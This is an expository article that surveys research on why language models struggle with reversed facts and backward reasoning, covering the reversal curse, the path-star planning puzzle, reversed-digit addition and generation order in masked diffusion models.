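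This success doesn't require much reasoning, since a model could copy the pattern of the three examples. But it rules out the simplest explanation of the reversal curse, that models can't turn "A is B" into "B is A". They can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, but not when they have to recall it from training.

### Reversed copies and the words they connect

Thirty people and a brief period of extra training may be too little for a model to learn properly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with a name, followed by six details such as birth date, university and employer. The researchers also trained the models to answer reversed questions about half the people, then tested them on the other half.

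The models could almost never produce even the person's first name when given all six details. Allen-Zhu and Li tried five differently worded biographies per person, shuffled the sentences and repeated the name in every one. They also tried larger models and as many as 5 million people. Accuracy improved only when they rewrote the biographies to put some details before the name, so the question no longer reversed the order of the training text.

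A simple remedy is to train the model on both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) added a reversed copy of every training text, while the model still predicted from left to right. They reversed the texts in several ways. Word reversal turns "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to". Another method keeps names intact, giving "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to", and a third cuts the text into random chunks and reverses their order.

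They tested these on the same kind of biographies, giving the model all six details and asking for the name:

| Reversed copies added to training | Full name correct, per cent | Last name alone correct, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Reversed word by word | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Reversed with names intact | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| Reversed in random chunks of up to 25 tokens | 99.8 | 1.1 |

Word-by-word reversal puts the details before the name and the last name before the first name, so the model can give the last name from the details but can't start with the first name. If the reversal keeps names intact, the model can write the whole name but fails when it has to begin with the last name. A person who knew that these details belonged to Anya Briar Forger could answer either question. The model seems to have learned which words come next, and when names are kept intact, it reaches "Forger"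 only by first writing "Anya Briar".

Sequential continuity describes these models' recall of stored facts fairly well. They can answer questions worded in new ways, but what they can retrieve depends closely on the order in which the training text presented the information.

Training on reversed copies also helped with the invented celebrities from the original experiment. When Golovneva and colleagues reversed the training sentences in random chunks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved from 0 to 99 per cent at retrieving a name from a description, and from 4 to 70 per cent at retrieving a description from a name. Reversing the order of individual tokens or words added only 2 or 3 points. The gain was much smaller for facts about real celebrities. Given a parent's name and ten attempts, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained from the start with reversed copies named the celebrity child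 in 10.4 per cent of cases, compared with 3.9 per cent for a model trained normally on the same number of tokens.

In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) use the chain rule of probability to describe the problem. A forward model's probabilities imply backward ones, but nothing in training makes the network give those values when it reads the later token first. They call this inconsistency between orders the factorization curse, and the reversal curse is one case of it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Wikipedia passages and tested it on questions drawn from them. It answered 21 per cent correctly when the questions followed the order of the text and 5.2 per cent when they reversed it.

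A model can also reverse statements that don't hold in reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", so a test that just swaps the two may reward a mistake. For example, Alice may like Bob without Bob liking Alice.

Kitouni and colleagues tested whether models mistakenly treat every relation as symmetrical, using chains of three invented names, A → B → C. A model should answer C when asked what B points to, and A when asked what points to B. A model trained on copies with the names reversed, but not marked as reversed, got about half of each kind of question right and gave the wrong neighbour 44 per cent of the time. When the reversed copies were marked, it got every question right. A high score on a reversal test with only two names could therefore come from treating every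 relation as symmetrical.

### One fact or two entries?

A remedy for the reversal curse would be more interesting if it gave the model a single representation of each fact that the model could use to answer any question about it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) looks for such a representation.

They first confirmed that ordinary next-token training still fails. One of their datasets had 40,000 statements, built from 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. They left out the reverse form of only 200 facts, so the training data included nearly every other fact in both directions, but the model still scored close to zero on those 200. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 also scored close to zero on each of the three datasets written in words after training on it. It is hard to blame these failures on a shortage of examples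 of the general rule.

They then blanked out some words in a copy of each statement, put that copy before the full statement, and trained the model to predict the full one. For "A > B", the model might be given "[blank] > B" and have to produce "A > B", which trains it to predict A from B. Accuracy on reversed questions rose to 99.5 per cent on the 40,000 statements, 45.0 per cent on invented celebrities and 16.7 per cent on comparisons between nonsense words. When the blanks never covered A, accuracy was 0 on all three.

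Even after that practice, the model seems to hold two separate entries for each fact, one for the forward question and one for the reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the network's internal states just before it answered the two questions about the same fact, and the states remained far apart. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish steps between a fact and its own reverse from steps between two unrelated facts, and it did no better than chance.

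That conclusion is tentative, because the classifier could detect only linear patterns and the distances come from 20 facts. But it agrees with what happened when A was never blanked out. The extra training appears to have added the missing link for each fact without teaching the model to infer one direction from the other, much as a student might learn a list of French words and then learn the same list again from English.

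These results don't prove that a forward model can never avoid the curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims in its title to have done so in autoregressive models. The 2026 experiments on Gemma-3 also used a far smaller model than today's strongest. Famous facts are a poor test of the strongest models because the largest training sets probably contain most of these facts in both orders. An obscure fact is a better test if the experimenter knows that it appears only once, in one order.

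### Problems that run from the answer to the question

A problem can also be reversed without changing the word order of its sentences. In the example of Janet's ducks, she earns 18 dollars by selling the eggs left after breakfast and baking at 2 dollars each. Suppose the problem gives the 18 dollars and leaves out how many eggs the ducks lay. The solver has to undo each step: 18 ÷ 2 = 9 eggs sold, and 9 + 4 + 3 = 16 eggs laid. This doesn't require recalling a stored fact or reading unfamiliar word order, so a failure here is more likely to be a failure of inference.

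*Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2025) tested whether models could reconstruct a question from the conclusion it had led to, using problems in symbolic reasoning, language understanding and common sense. The models handled different kinds of input well but couldn't always reason backward. They improved when told to reconsider the structure of the problem before answering.

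The improvement after the instruction is more informative than the initial failure, because an instruction adds no knowledge and doesn't change the model's parameters. The models must already have had the ability to do whatever they did better afterwards. A lack of practice could explain why they needed the instruction, since textbook problems involve finding the answer far more often than finding a missing premise.

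Backward problems can also be harder in themselves, as factoring is harder than multiplying. Many questions also have the same answer. If all we know is that Janet earns 18 dollars, she might have sold nine eggs at two dollars each or six at three. A fair comparison would use problems with one missing premise, a unique solution and about as much calculation in each direction.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

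Reversing a list of words requires almost no knowledge, and the procedure is the same for every list, so a system that carried it out would do equally well whatever the words. But McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 reversed 97 per cent of lists correctly when the right output was a probable sentence and only 53 per cent when it was an improbable string of words.

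McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from how developers train such models. They argue that training on next-word prediction should draw a model towards probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They found the same pattern in several other tasks. For example, on a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the right answer was probable and 13 per cent when it was improbable.

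The common version of that cipher moves letters 13 places, and GPT-4 did much worse with the rarer version that moves them 12. One message should have read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent and has the right first letter, the right number of words and the right length for each of its first four words. So GPT-4 was using the coded message to some extent, but most of the sentence came from its tendency to produce likely text.

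These results count against a version of structured inference in which the model carries out each step exactly, but they fit a noisier version. Suppose a model's decoding steps favour the right word over a rival by 9 to 1. If the right word is also 20 times as common as the rival, the combined odds are 180 to 1 in its favour. If the rival is 20 times as common, the odds are 9 to 20, and the model picks the rival. The decoding is the same in both cases, but the answer changes with how common the model expects each word to be.

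The scores on improbable answers are harder to explain as pure continuation. GPT-4 got 53 per cent of the improbable lists right, which is far too many for guessing because a list of words has so many possible orders. Choosing likely continuations would mostly have produced a more natural order. GPT-4 must have used the positions of the words in the input, which is at least a small computation.

The 97 per cent is relevant to the claim that models can't understand reversed text. When the right output is an ordinary sentence, the input is that sentence written backwards, word by word. GPT-4 nearly always restored the sentence, though its knowledge of normal sentences must have helped, and it was larger and more thoroughly trained than Llama 2. Still, a model that can restore a reversed passage can then read it normally, whatever its loss on the reversed version.

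Training for reasoning reduces the influence of probability without removing it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. It did much better than its predecessors on many tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

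On ordinary lists, o1-preview sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order. A difference appeared only when every word began with *i*, so that the model had to compare later letters. It also tended to write longer chains of thought when the right answer was improbable. It made acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per cent for first letters, but used far more tokens on the second-letter task.

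That extra effort looks more like a person working carefully on an unfamiliar task than a system that can't do it. The percentages are two years old and come from a preview model, so they are a poor guide to how large the effect is now.

### Which of these failures count against inference?

High loss on reversed text is evidence that the model is unfamiliar with such text. The reversal curse is evidence about how models store facts, and it refutes one claim about inference, that a model works out the consequences of a fact as it learns it. Failures on backward problems and on problems with improbable answers come closer to testing inference from what is in the prompt. On these tasks, the models' ability is more unreliable than absent.

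The strongest evidence of missing inference in this research comes from a test without reversal. Allen-Zhu and Li asked their models whether an invented person had been born in an even-numbered month. The models could state every person's birth month perfectly, but when they had to answer directly, they needed 10,000 training questions to reach 75 per cent accuracy on new people, where guessing would give 50. The question only requires recalling the month and checking whether its number is even, and the models couldn't reliably do both without writing anything down.

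When the models wrote the month first, they got 94.2 per cent right, and most of the remaining errors came from recalling the wrong month. The answer therefore depended on an intermediate fact, as structured inference requires, but only once the model had written that fact down. The same researchers note that GPT-4 can determine whether the sum of two small numbers in its prompt is even without writing down the sum, so the difficulty seems specific to facts stored in the parameters.

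Writing out steps can even help a model find earlier text when it has learned to recall that text only forwards. GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 per cent of the time but the previous sentence only 0.8 per cent. It could find the previous verse of the Bible, however, by writing down the number of the verse it had been given, say 9:5, subtracting one to get 9:4, and reciting that verse forwards.

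## Why does reversing the output make some problems solvable?

Writing the verse number first helped GPT-4 because it replaced a recall the model couldn't do with one it could. Changing the order of an answer can have a similar effect. On one small puzzle, models that write the solution forwards do no better than guessing, but models that write it backwards are almost always right.

### A puzzle with one real decision

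Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the path-star task as a minimal problem that requires looking ahead. Picture three roads leaving a central town, number 7. One runs through 12 and 5 to 31, another through 40 and 18 to 9, and the third through 26 and 3 to 44. The model doesn't get a map. It reads the links in random order, each with the town nearer the centre first:

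18–9, 7–26, 5–31, 7–12, 3–44, 40–18, 12–5, 26–3, 7–40

The model then reads the start, 7, and the goal, 9, and has to write the path 7, 40, 18, 9. The numbers change from puzzle to puzzle, so it can't memorise which town follows which.

The first step is the hard one, because three links begin with 7 and none of them shows where its road ends. To choose 40, the model has to follow the roads outwards or trace one back from 9. In reverse the model has no choices to make, because only one link ends in 9, one in 18 and one in 40.

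Bachmann and Nagarajan took GPT-2 Large, pretrained on English text, trained it on 200,000 puzzles of a single shape, and tested it on new puzzles of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of answers that were entirely correct. Path lengths include the centre and the goal.

| Arms × nodes per path | 2 × 5 | 2 × 20 | 5 × 5 | 10 × 5 | 20 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an arm | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
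| Path written forwards | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Path written backwards | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Forwards, trained without the correct prefix | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| First node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

A small transformer and Mamba, a model with a different design, were both trained from scratch. They also did no better than guessing when writing forwards and scored at least 96 per cent when writing backwards, except on the twenty-arm puzzle, which they failed in both directions.

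### Most of the tokens right, without a plan

Teacher forcing is the usual practice of supplying the correct earlier tokens during training. In the example, the model has to predict 18 after reading the puzzle and the correct prefix "7, 40". It can do this by finding the link that begins with 40 and copying the other number. It can predict 9 after 18 the same way, so only predicting 40 requires knowing where the path leads.

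Bachmann and Nagarajan call this one-step lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do sums by tapping his hoof but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues. The model learns the lookup quickly because it is simple. The later nodes then contribute almost nothing to the loss, so only the first node still provides a training signal about the goal.

A single token provides a poor training signal. To get from 9 to 40, the network has to find the node before 9, then the node before that, and so on until it reaches a neighbour of the centre. If any lookup is wrong, the result is an unrelated number. A nearly correct procedure therefore has no lower loss than a completely wrong one, so the loss can't guide training gradually toward the correct procedure. Under Bachmann and Nagarajan's assumptions, the search for that procedure grows exponentially with the length of the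 path. With ten possible operations at each of four steps, for example, there would be 10,000 procedures to search.

They also tested for the cheat directly. After training, they gave the model a first node picked at random from the centre's neighbours, which was often on the wrong arm. On puzzles with up to ten arms, GPT-2 Large followed that node's arm to the end at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

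This is the clearest case in the reversal research of local continuation being mistaken for planning. With five arms and five nodes per path, a model that has learned only the lookup gets the first step of a new puzzle right one time in five. Given the correct prefix, it gets the other three steps right every time, so it correctly predicts 80 per cent of the nodes after the centre. Its loss is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on the first of those nodes and zero on the rest, which averages 0.40 nats and gives a perplexity of 1.5. Those scores would look excellent on a training chart, but the model still writes the wrong path four times out of five. Sequential continuity describes its behaviour almost perfectly, since it picks each node from the one before and ignores the goal.

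### Is the direction at fault, or the training?

The last two rows of the table begin to separate the two. For the first, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct prefix with dummy tokens during both training and testing, so the model had to predict the whole path, still in forward order, from the puzzle alone. GPT-2 Large now solved short puzzles with up to ten arms and scored 98.8 per cent with two arms and ten nodes per path. During training on the five-arm puzzle, it became accurate on the later nodes first, which suggests it was learning to work back from the goal internally.

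However, the method did not work reliably. GPT-2 Large scored zero on puzzles with the longest paths and on those with twenty arms, the small transformer solved only the easiest puzzle, and Mamba solved none.

In the last row, the model had to output only the first node. This also removes the cheat, but accuracy stayed at chance, so removing the cheat is not enough. The later nodes seem to help when the model has to work them out itself, because they give it easier steps to learn.

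In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to write the path forwards, using up to 100 million freshly generated puzzles. The models still failed on the ordinary task, even when the whole graph had only nine nodes. Several modest changes made it learnable, including hiding parts of the correct path during training, training on graphs of different lengths, and naming any node on the right arm as the goal instead of always the last one. Training on certain branching trees also taught models to solve the unbranched puzzles.

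Varying the length or the goal leaves the correct prefix in place, so the model can still cheat on the later nodes, but it learns to plan the first step anyway. Frydenlund concludes that the root of the problem is the original task's lack of easier versions, not the cheat. If the goal in our example were 18, a single lookup would give 40. Once a model has learned this, it can add a second lookup for the goal 9, but in the original task every goal is equally far away.

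None of these remedies worked reliably as the graphs grew, and success sometimes depended on details of the data. With a set-up closer to the original, varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs. Frydenlund also doubts that the task is mainly about planning. In one experiment, models first had to write down which end node each neighbour of the centre led to. This only requires following each arm, not choosing between them, yet just 4 of 80 runs learned the task.

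*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case that forward models can learn the standard puzzle. Trainin and colleagues trained forward models to predict the list of links as well as the path, much as ordinary language-model training covers the whole text. With enough examples, these models reached near-perfect accuracy. Their accuracy rose in two jumps separated by a long plateau, which the researchers interpret as learning single links first and chains of links later. The forward models needed many more examples than models free to start from the goal, and the difference widened as the graphs grew. The difference disappeared when both had to write the path backwards.

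Another remedy changes only what the model predicts during training. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next two tokens at once instead of one. On puzzles with two arms and five nodes per path, ordinary training left accuracy at 50 per cent, while predicting one extra token raised it to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples. At test time, both models wrote one token at a time from left to right. In a simplified two-layer transformer, the first layer attended to the goal and the second to the node before it, so the model was searching backward before it wrote anything. A larger model showed a similar pattern.

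The benefit extended beyond star graphs. On a logic problem that asks which statements must be true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent with ordinary training to 87.5 per cent when the model predicted seven tokens at once. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, the same change raised accuracy only from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent.

A forward model can also succeed if it has memorized the graph. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on the links of one very large star graph, along with complete paths to some of its end nodes. The models could then write the paths to other end nodes, though they had never seen those paths in full. On large graphs, the training data had to include each link in both directions to avoid the reversal curse. The network appears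 to have arranged the nodes internally so that their positions reflected distances on the graph, which made finding a path more like moving towards a known position than looking up each link in turn.

The forward failure therefore belongs mainly to the supervision. Left-to-right writing makes the first step harder to learn, but it doesn't make it unlearnable.

### How far ahead can a forward model look?

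Even with good supervision, a forward model has to do a lot of computation before its first token. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how much in *The Depth Ceiling* by asking models for only the first node, with no written working. They trained each model on paths of a single length, so it couldn't build up from shorter ones.

A small transformer trained from scratch did better than chance when the goal was three links from the centre, but not four. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five links after further training. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven with its reasoning mode switched off and some worked examples in the prompt. (In Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest puzzles the goal is four links away, so their chance-level scores on the first node fit this pattern.)

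Models that had learned the five-link puzzle could solve some puzzles with up to eight links, even though models trained directly on six, seven or eight links never did better than chance. So the networks can carry out a longer search than they can learn from right and wrong answers alone.

The limit nearly vanished when models could write out the search. Xu and colleagues trained models to trace the path back from the goal in a chain of thought before giving the first node, and the models solved puzzles with twenty links after only 20 training updates. They still produced every token from left to right, but they wrote the easy steps before the hard one.

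### Less to work out at each step

A model that writes the path backwards gets the same benefit from the order of its answer. It needs only one link to justify each node, whereas a model writing forwards needs three links (18–9, 40–18 and 7–40) to justify the 40 in our example. *Insertion Based Sequence Generation with Learnable Order Dynamics* (2026) observes that a related graph puzzle becomes "trivial even for a local model" if the model generates the path from its ends towards the junction.

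The backward model solves the five-arm puzzle with the same kind of one-step lookup that let the forward model cheat. When the output is reversed, that lookup is enough to solve the whole puzzle, so the jump from 19.4 to 99.6 per cent doesn't mean that the backward model plans better.

Masked diffusion models, which can fill in blanks in any order, also tend to work backwards, which is easier. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), they reached nearly 100 per cent on a five-arm puzzle where forward models stayed near 20 per cent. Trainin and colleagues found that such a model usually filled in the path from the goal to the start. They conclude that these models "did not actually learn to 'lookahead'" but had found an efficient shortcut.

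Whether reversing helps also depends on the map, specifically on which end of the route has the junction. If the model had to travel from 9 to the centre at 7, writing the route forwards would be easy, and writing it backwards would mean choosing among three roads. The same principle applies to the multiplication experiments at Apple and the products of primes, where the order determines whether the model has to multiply or undo a multiplication.

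### Why addition is easier from the right

Addition has a similar junction because carries move left. In 478 + 356, the units are added first: 8 + 6 = 14, which gives a 4 and carries 1. The tens are 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, which gives a 3 and carries 1. The hundreds are 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834.

A model that writes the answer in the usual order has to begin with the 8. The hundreds column alone gives 7, so the model has to compute the carry from the tens before it writes the first digit. Here, 7 + 5 is enough to determine that carry. In other sums, it also depends on the ones column. For example, 478 + 321 is 799, but 478 + 322 is 800, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer.

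When adding two numbers, a model that writes the last digit first can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. For example, if that column has an 8 and a 6 with a 4 below them, it must have produced a carry. However long the numbers are, each new digit depends on at most five others: the two in its own column, the two in the previous column, and the answer digit already written below those two.

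Lee and colleagues trained small models on reversed answers in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023). According to Bachmann and Nagarajan, that study and another from the same year found that models needed far fewer examples to learn addition this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan compared the two orders on three-digit sums and added a third version, which kept the usual order but didn't give the model the correct earlier digits of the answer during training. Models learned fastest with reversed answers, almost as fast without the earlier digits, and slowest with standard training.

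The result without a prefix suggests that supplying the correct digits also slows learning here. Bachmann and Nagarajan are less sure how, but they suspect that the leading digits reveal something about the later ones. Suppose a model is adding two random single digits and is given the tens digit of the answer, which is 1. Of the 45 pairs that sum to 10 or more, nine have a sum ending in 0 and none has a sum ending in 9, so the model can predict the units digit better than chance without adding anything.

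A forward model can also get most sums right with an incomplete method. Suppose it works out the hundreds digit from the hundreds and tens columns alone, assuming that the units never produce a carry. The digit will be wrong only when the tens digits add up to exactly 9 and the units do produce a carry. The tens digits add up to 9 in 10 per cent of random sums, and the units produce a carry in 45 per cent of those, so the hundreds digit is wrong in just 4.5 per cent of sums. An overall accuracy score would barely distinguish this model from one that handles carries properly, but on a test made up of sums like 478 + 322, it would get every hundreds digit wrong.

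Reversing the answer matters less in practice now than it did for those small models. A current chatbot can add the columns from right to left in its chain of thought and then write the result in the usual order, or run a short program to do the sum.

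## What happens when a model can write in any order?

A forward model that has to give its answer before its working can't use working it hasn't written yet. A masked diffusion language model can fill in the working first, even when the answer comes first on the page. An experimenter can also make one trained network fill in the same page in different orders, which avoids having to compare separately trained networks, as happens with backward models.

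### Filling in blanks, round by round

Training a masked diffusion model involves picking a random masking rate between 0 and 1 for each text and masking each token with that probability. The network then predicts the masked tokens from the remaining tokens on both sides. The loss counts only the masked tokens and is divided by the masking rate to compensate for there being fewer of them at low rates.

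With the text "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31", one training step may hide the last number, which trains the network to subtract. Another may hide the 5, which trains it to work back from the result. Any half of the tokens is as likely to stay visible as any other half, so the network is trained to predict beginnings from endings as often as the reverse.

To generate text, the software puts a user-chosen number of blanks after the prompt. In each round, the network gives probabilities for every blank at once. The software keeps the one or few most confident predictions and leaves the rest blank for the next round. A token normally stays once the software has filled it in.

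Suppose three boxes hold 12 eggs each, 5 of the eggs break, and the user asks how many whole eggs remain. The user wants the answer first and the working after it. To keep the example short, only four numbers are blank:

Answer: ▢. Working: 3 × 12 = ▢, ▢ − 5 = ▢.

The table gives the network's best guess for each blank, with an invented probability. The guess the software keeps in each round is in bold.

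| Round | Answer: ▢ | 3 × 12 = ▢ | ▢ − 5 | = ▢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 (0.40) | **36 (0.90)** | 36 (0.80) | 31 (0.45) |
| 2 | 31 (0.50) | 36 | **36 (0.98)** | 31 (0.65) |
| 3 | 31 (0.70) | 36 | 36 | **31 (0.97)** |
| 4 | **31 (0.99)** | 36 | 36 | 31 |

The answer appears first on the page, but the model fills it in last, when it can use the whole calculation. A forward model would have had to write the answer first, using only the question.

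By the chain rule, a network with perfect probabilities would give a finished text the same total probability in every filling order. In real networks the total varies with the order, so Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Based Sampler for Diffusion Language Models*, look for the order that makes a text most probable. They tested LLaDA-1.5, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on four sets of maths and coding problems. Changing only the rule for picking the next blank raised the model's average score from 50.98 to 52.84 per cent.

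### Asking for the answer first

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same problems in two formats, with the working either before or after the answer. LLaDA-8B is a masked diffusion model trained from scratch. Dream-7B is also a diffusion model, but its developers started from the parameters of a forward model. Qwen2.5-7B is an ordinary forward model.

The researchers used GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH-500, and their own test, ReasonOrderQA. In each of ReasonOrderQA's 1,000 problems, the model has to evaluate a formula using three or four numbers hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The formulas have four levels of difficulty, from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W.

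| Per cent correct on ReasonOrderQA | Working first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 | 29.4 |
| LLaDA-8B, most confident blank first | 69.0 | 57.3 |
| LLaDA-8B, blanks in random order | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| LLaDA-8B, forced left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 |

Qwen was much the better model when it could reason first and much the worse when it couldn't. On GSM8K the gap between the formats was 67 for Qwen, 46 for Dream and only 2 for LLaDA. (Yu and colleagues call the 67 a relative drop, but it looks like a difference in percentage points, since they give 67 as the maximum and Qwen's relative drop on ReasonOrderQA was 68 per cent. They also put LLaDA's largest relative drop at 14 per cent in the abstract and 4 in the conclusion, while the scores above give 17.)

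According to Yu and colleagues, LLaDA is stable because it assigns lower probabilities to harder answers and so fills them in after easier tokens. In the answer-first format, LLaDA had its answer in place after 10 of 256 rounds at the easiest level, 13 at the second, 63 at the third and 203 at the hardest. When the researchers forced it to fill in blanks from left to right, the answer was in place after 10 to 13 rounds at every level.

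The delay is real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. At the hardest level, LLaDA took longest to settle on an answer and got only one problem in 109 right. At the third level, its right answers arrived after about 30 rounds on average, compared with 63 for all answers, so a long delay more often led to a wrong answer than a right one. At the easiest level, LLaDA settled the answer by round 10 and was nearly always right, although it couldn't reliably predict the list of hidden numbers until round 87. It must have found and added those numbers inside the network, without waiting for the written list.

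The last row of the table is better evidence, because only the filling order changes. Forcing LLaDA to go from left to right lowered its score by 5 points when the working came first and by 10 points when the answer came first, so deciding the answer late helps. But LLaDA still scored 47.2 per cent when it had to answer early, against 29.4 for Qwen, so nearly two-thirds of its lead in the answer-first format has some other cause. One possibility is that a diffusion model can use the blank positions for extra internal calculation.

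Yu and colleagues find that the advantage weakens when the answer is about as easy as its working, or when the output is long. At the second level, X + Y − Z, nothing clearly favoured leaving the answer until last, and accuracy stopped at about 55 per cent after 20 rounds. With 64 blanks, the network could predict the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 rounds, but with 256 it took between 20 and 87. The weakness on long outputs matters because hard problems need long working. Dream's large loss on GSM8K also suggests that a diffusion model can keep a dependence on left-to-right order from the forward model it started as.

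### What repeated attempts reveal

In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that writing in any order is often a handicap for mathematics and programming, whereas *Thinking Out of Order* makes it look like an advantage. They kept the requested format the same and changed only how the software filled it in.

Their measure is pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. To estimate it, they generate a larger number of attempts, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*. Then:

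pass-at-k = 1 − (ways to choose *k* wrong attempts) / (ways to choose any *k* attempts) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 2 of 10 attempts at a problem are right, pass-at-1 is 0.2. For *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of these contain only wrong attempts, so pass-at-5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The score for each test is the average over its problems. Ni and colleagues care about pass-at-*k* because reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one.

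They tested LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. In free order, the software picked the most confident blank within a block of 32 positions and completed each block before starting the next. In left-to-right order, it always filled the leftmost blank. These are the results for LLaDA-8B:

| Per cent solved | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP | HumanEval |
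|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, free order | 78.6 | 30.4 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| One attempt, left to right | 78.0 | 27.9 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| 128 attempts, free order | 97.0 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| 128 attempts, left to right | 99.0 | 75.6 | 78.7 | 83.0 |

Free order did slightly better than left-to-right order with a single attempt, but clearly worse with many. With 1,024 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, free order solved only one problem (0.6 per cent) that left-to-right order missed, while left-to-right order solved 35 (21.3 per cent) that free order missed.

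On the maths tests, a problem counts as solved if the final number is right, even when the working is faulty, and more attempts make a lucky answer more likely. The programming results are more reliable because a program has to pass its tests, and the gap is widest there.

Ni and colleagues found that many of the tokens a model postpones in free order are connecting words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since". Suppose a solution has reached "There are 36 eggs." The next word might be "But", which would introduce the broken ones, or "So", which would lead to a wrong conclusion. When writing from left to right, the model has to sample one of these words before it knows what follows, and different attempts take different paths. In free order, it may first fill in some easy words further on, such as "the answer is", after which only "So" fits the gap. Consistent with this account, the model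 was much less uncertain about connecting words on MATH-500 when it filled them in late, although its average uncertainty over all tokens was about the same in both orders.

The account is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by filling in the connecting words early and leaving the rest free. They did vary how much freedom the model had over the order. On HumanEval, the larger the block within which it could choose, the fewer problems it solved in 8, 32 or 128 attempts. Choosing tokens more randomly improved the free-order results, but the best of them still fell short of the best left-to-right result. A completely random order often produced broken text, and single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K fell to 43.3 per cent.

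Left-to-right order also worked well for further training. After reinforcement learning on solutions written from left to right, LLaDA-8B scored 89.1 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 82.2 after the same training in a fixed random order. In the final test, the model could again write in any order within each block.

*Rethinking Reasoning with MDLMs* (2025) reports that the usual methods for writing in any order either still fill in a large share of tokens from left to right (nearly half on GSM8K) or do worse than strict left-to-right order.

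### Do the two results conflict?

Yu and colleagues changed where the answer appears on the page, while Ni and colleagues changed the order in which the model fills the page in. When the answer comes first on the page, a model that works from left to right must generate it before the working it depends on, so left-to-right order should hurt. When the working comes first, the model generates each step after the steps it depends on, so the same order should be harmless or helpful. The results roughly matched both predictions.

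The single-attempt scores also agree. When the working came before the answer, free order beat left-to-right order by 5 points on ReasonOrderQA and by 0.6 to 6 points on the four tests in *The Flexibility Trap*. Left-to-right order scored higher only when models had many attempts, and Yu and colleagues gave each model only one attempt.

Researchers disagree over whether choosing the order by confidence reliably delays the answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer First, Reason Later* that it often doesn't. They gave LLaDA-8B 512 blanks to fill for each MATH-500 problem, with the working placed before the answer and no division into blocks. In 73.9 per cent of responses, the model settled the answer before it had settled half of the working. The typical answer was in place 23 per cent of the way through the rounds, compared with 50 per cent for the typical token of working.

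The researchers then restricted the model to filling blanks within 16 positions of the leftmost blank, which forced it to write the answer later. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.1 points. On GSM8K, with the instruction to think step by step, it rose from 74.3 to 83.2 per cent. With a plainer instruction, the restriction corrected 59.5 per cent of the wrong responses in which the answer had come early, but only 16.4 per cent of the other wrong responses.

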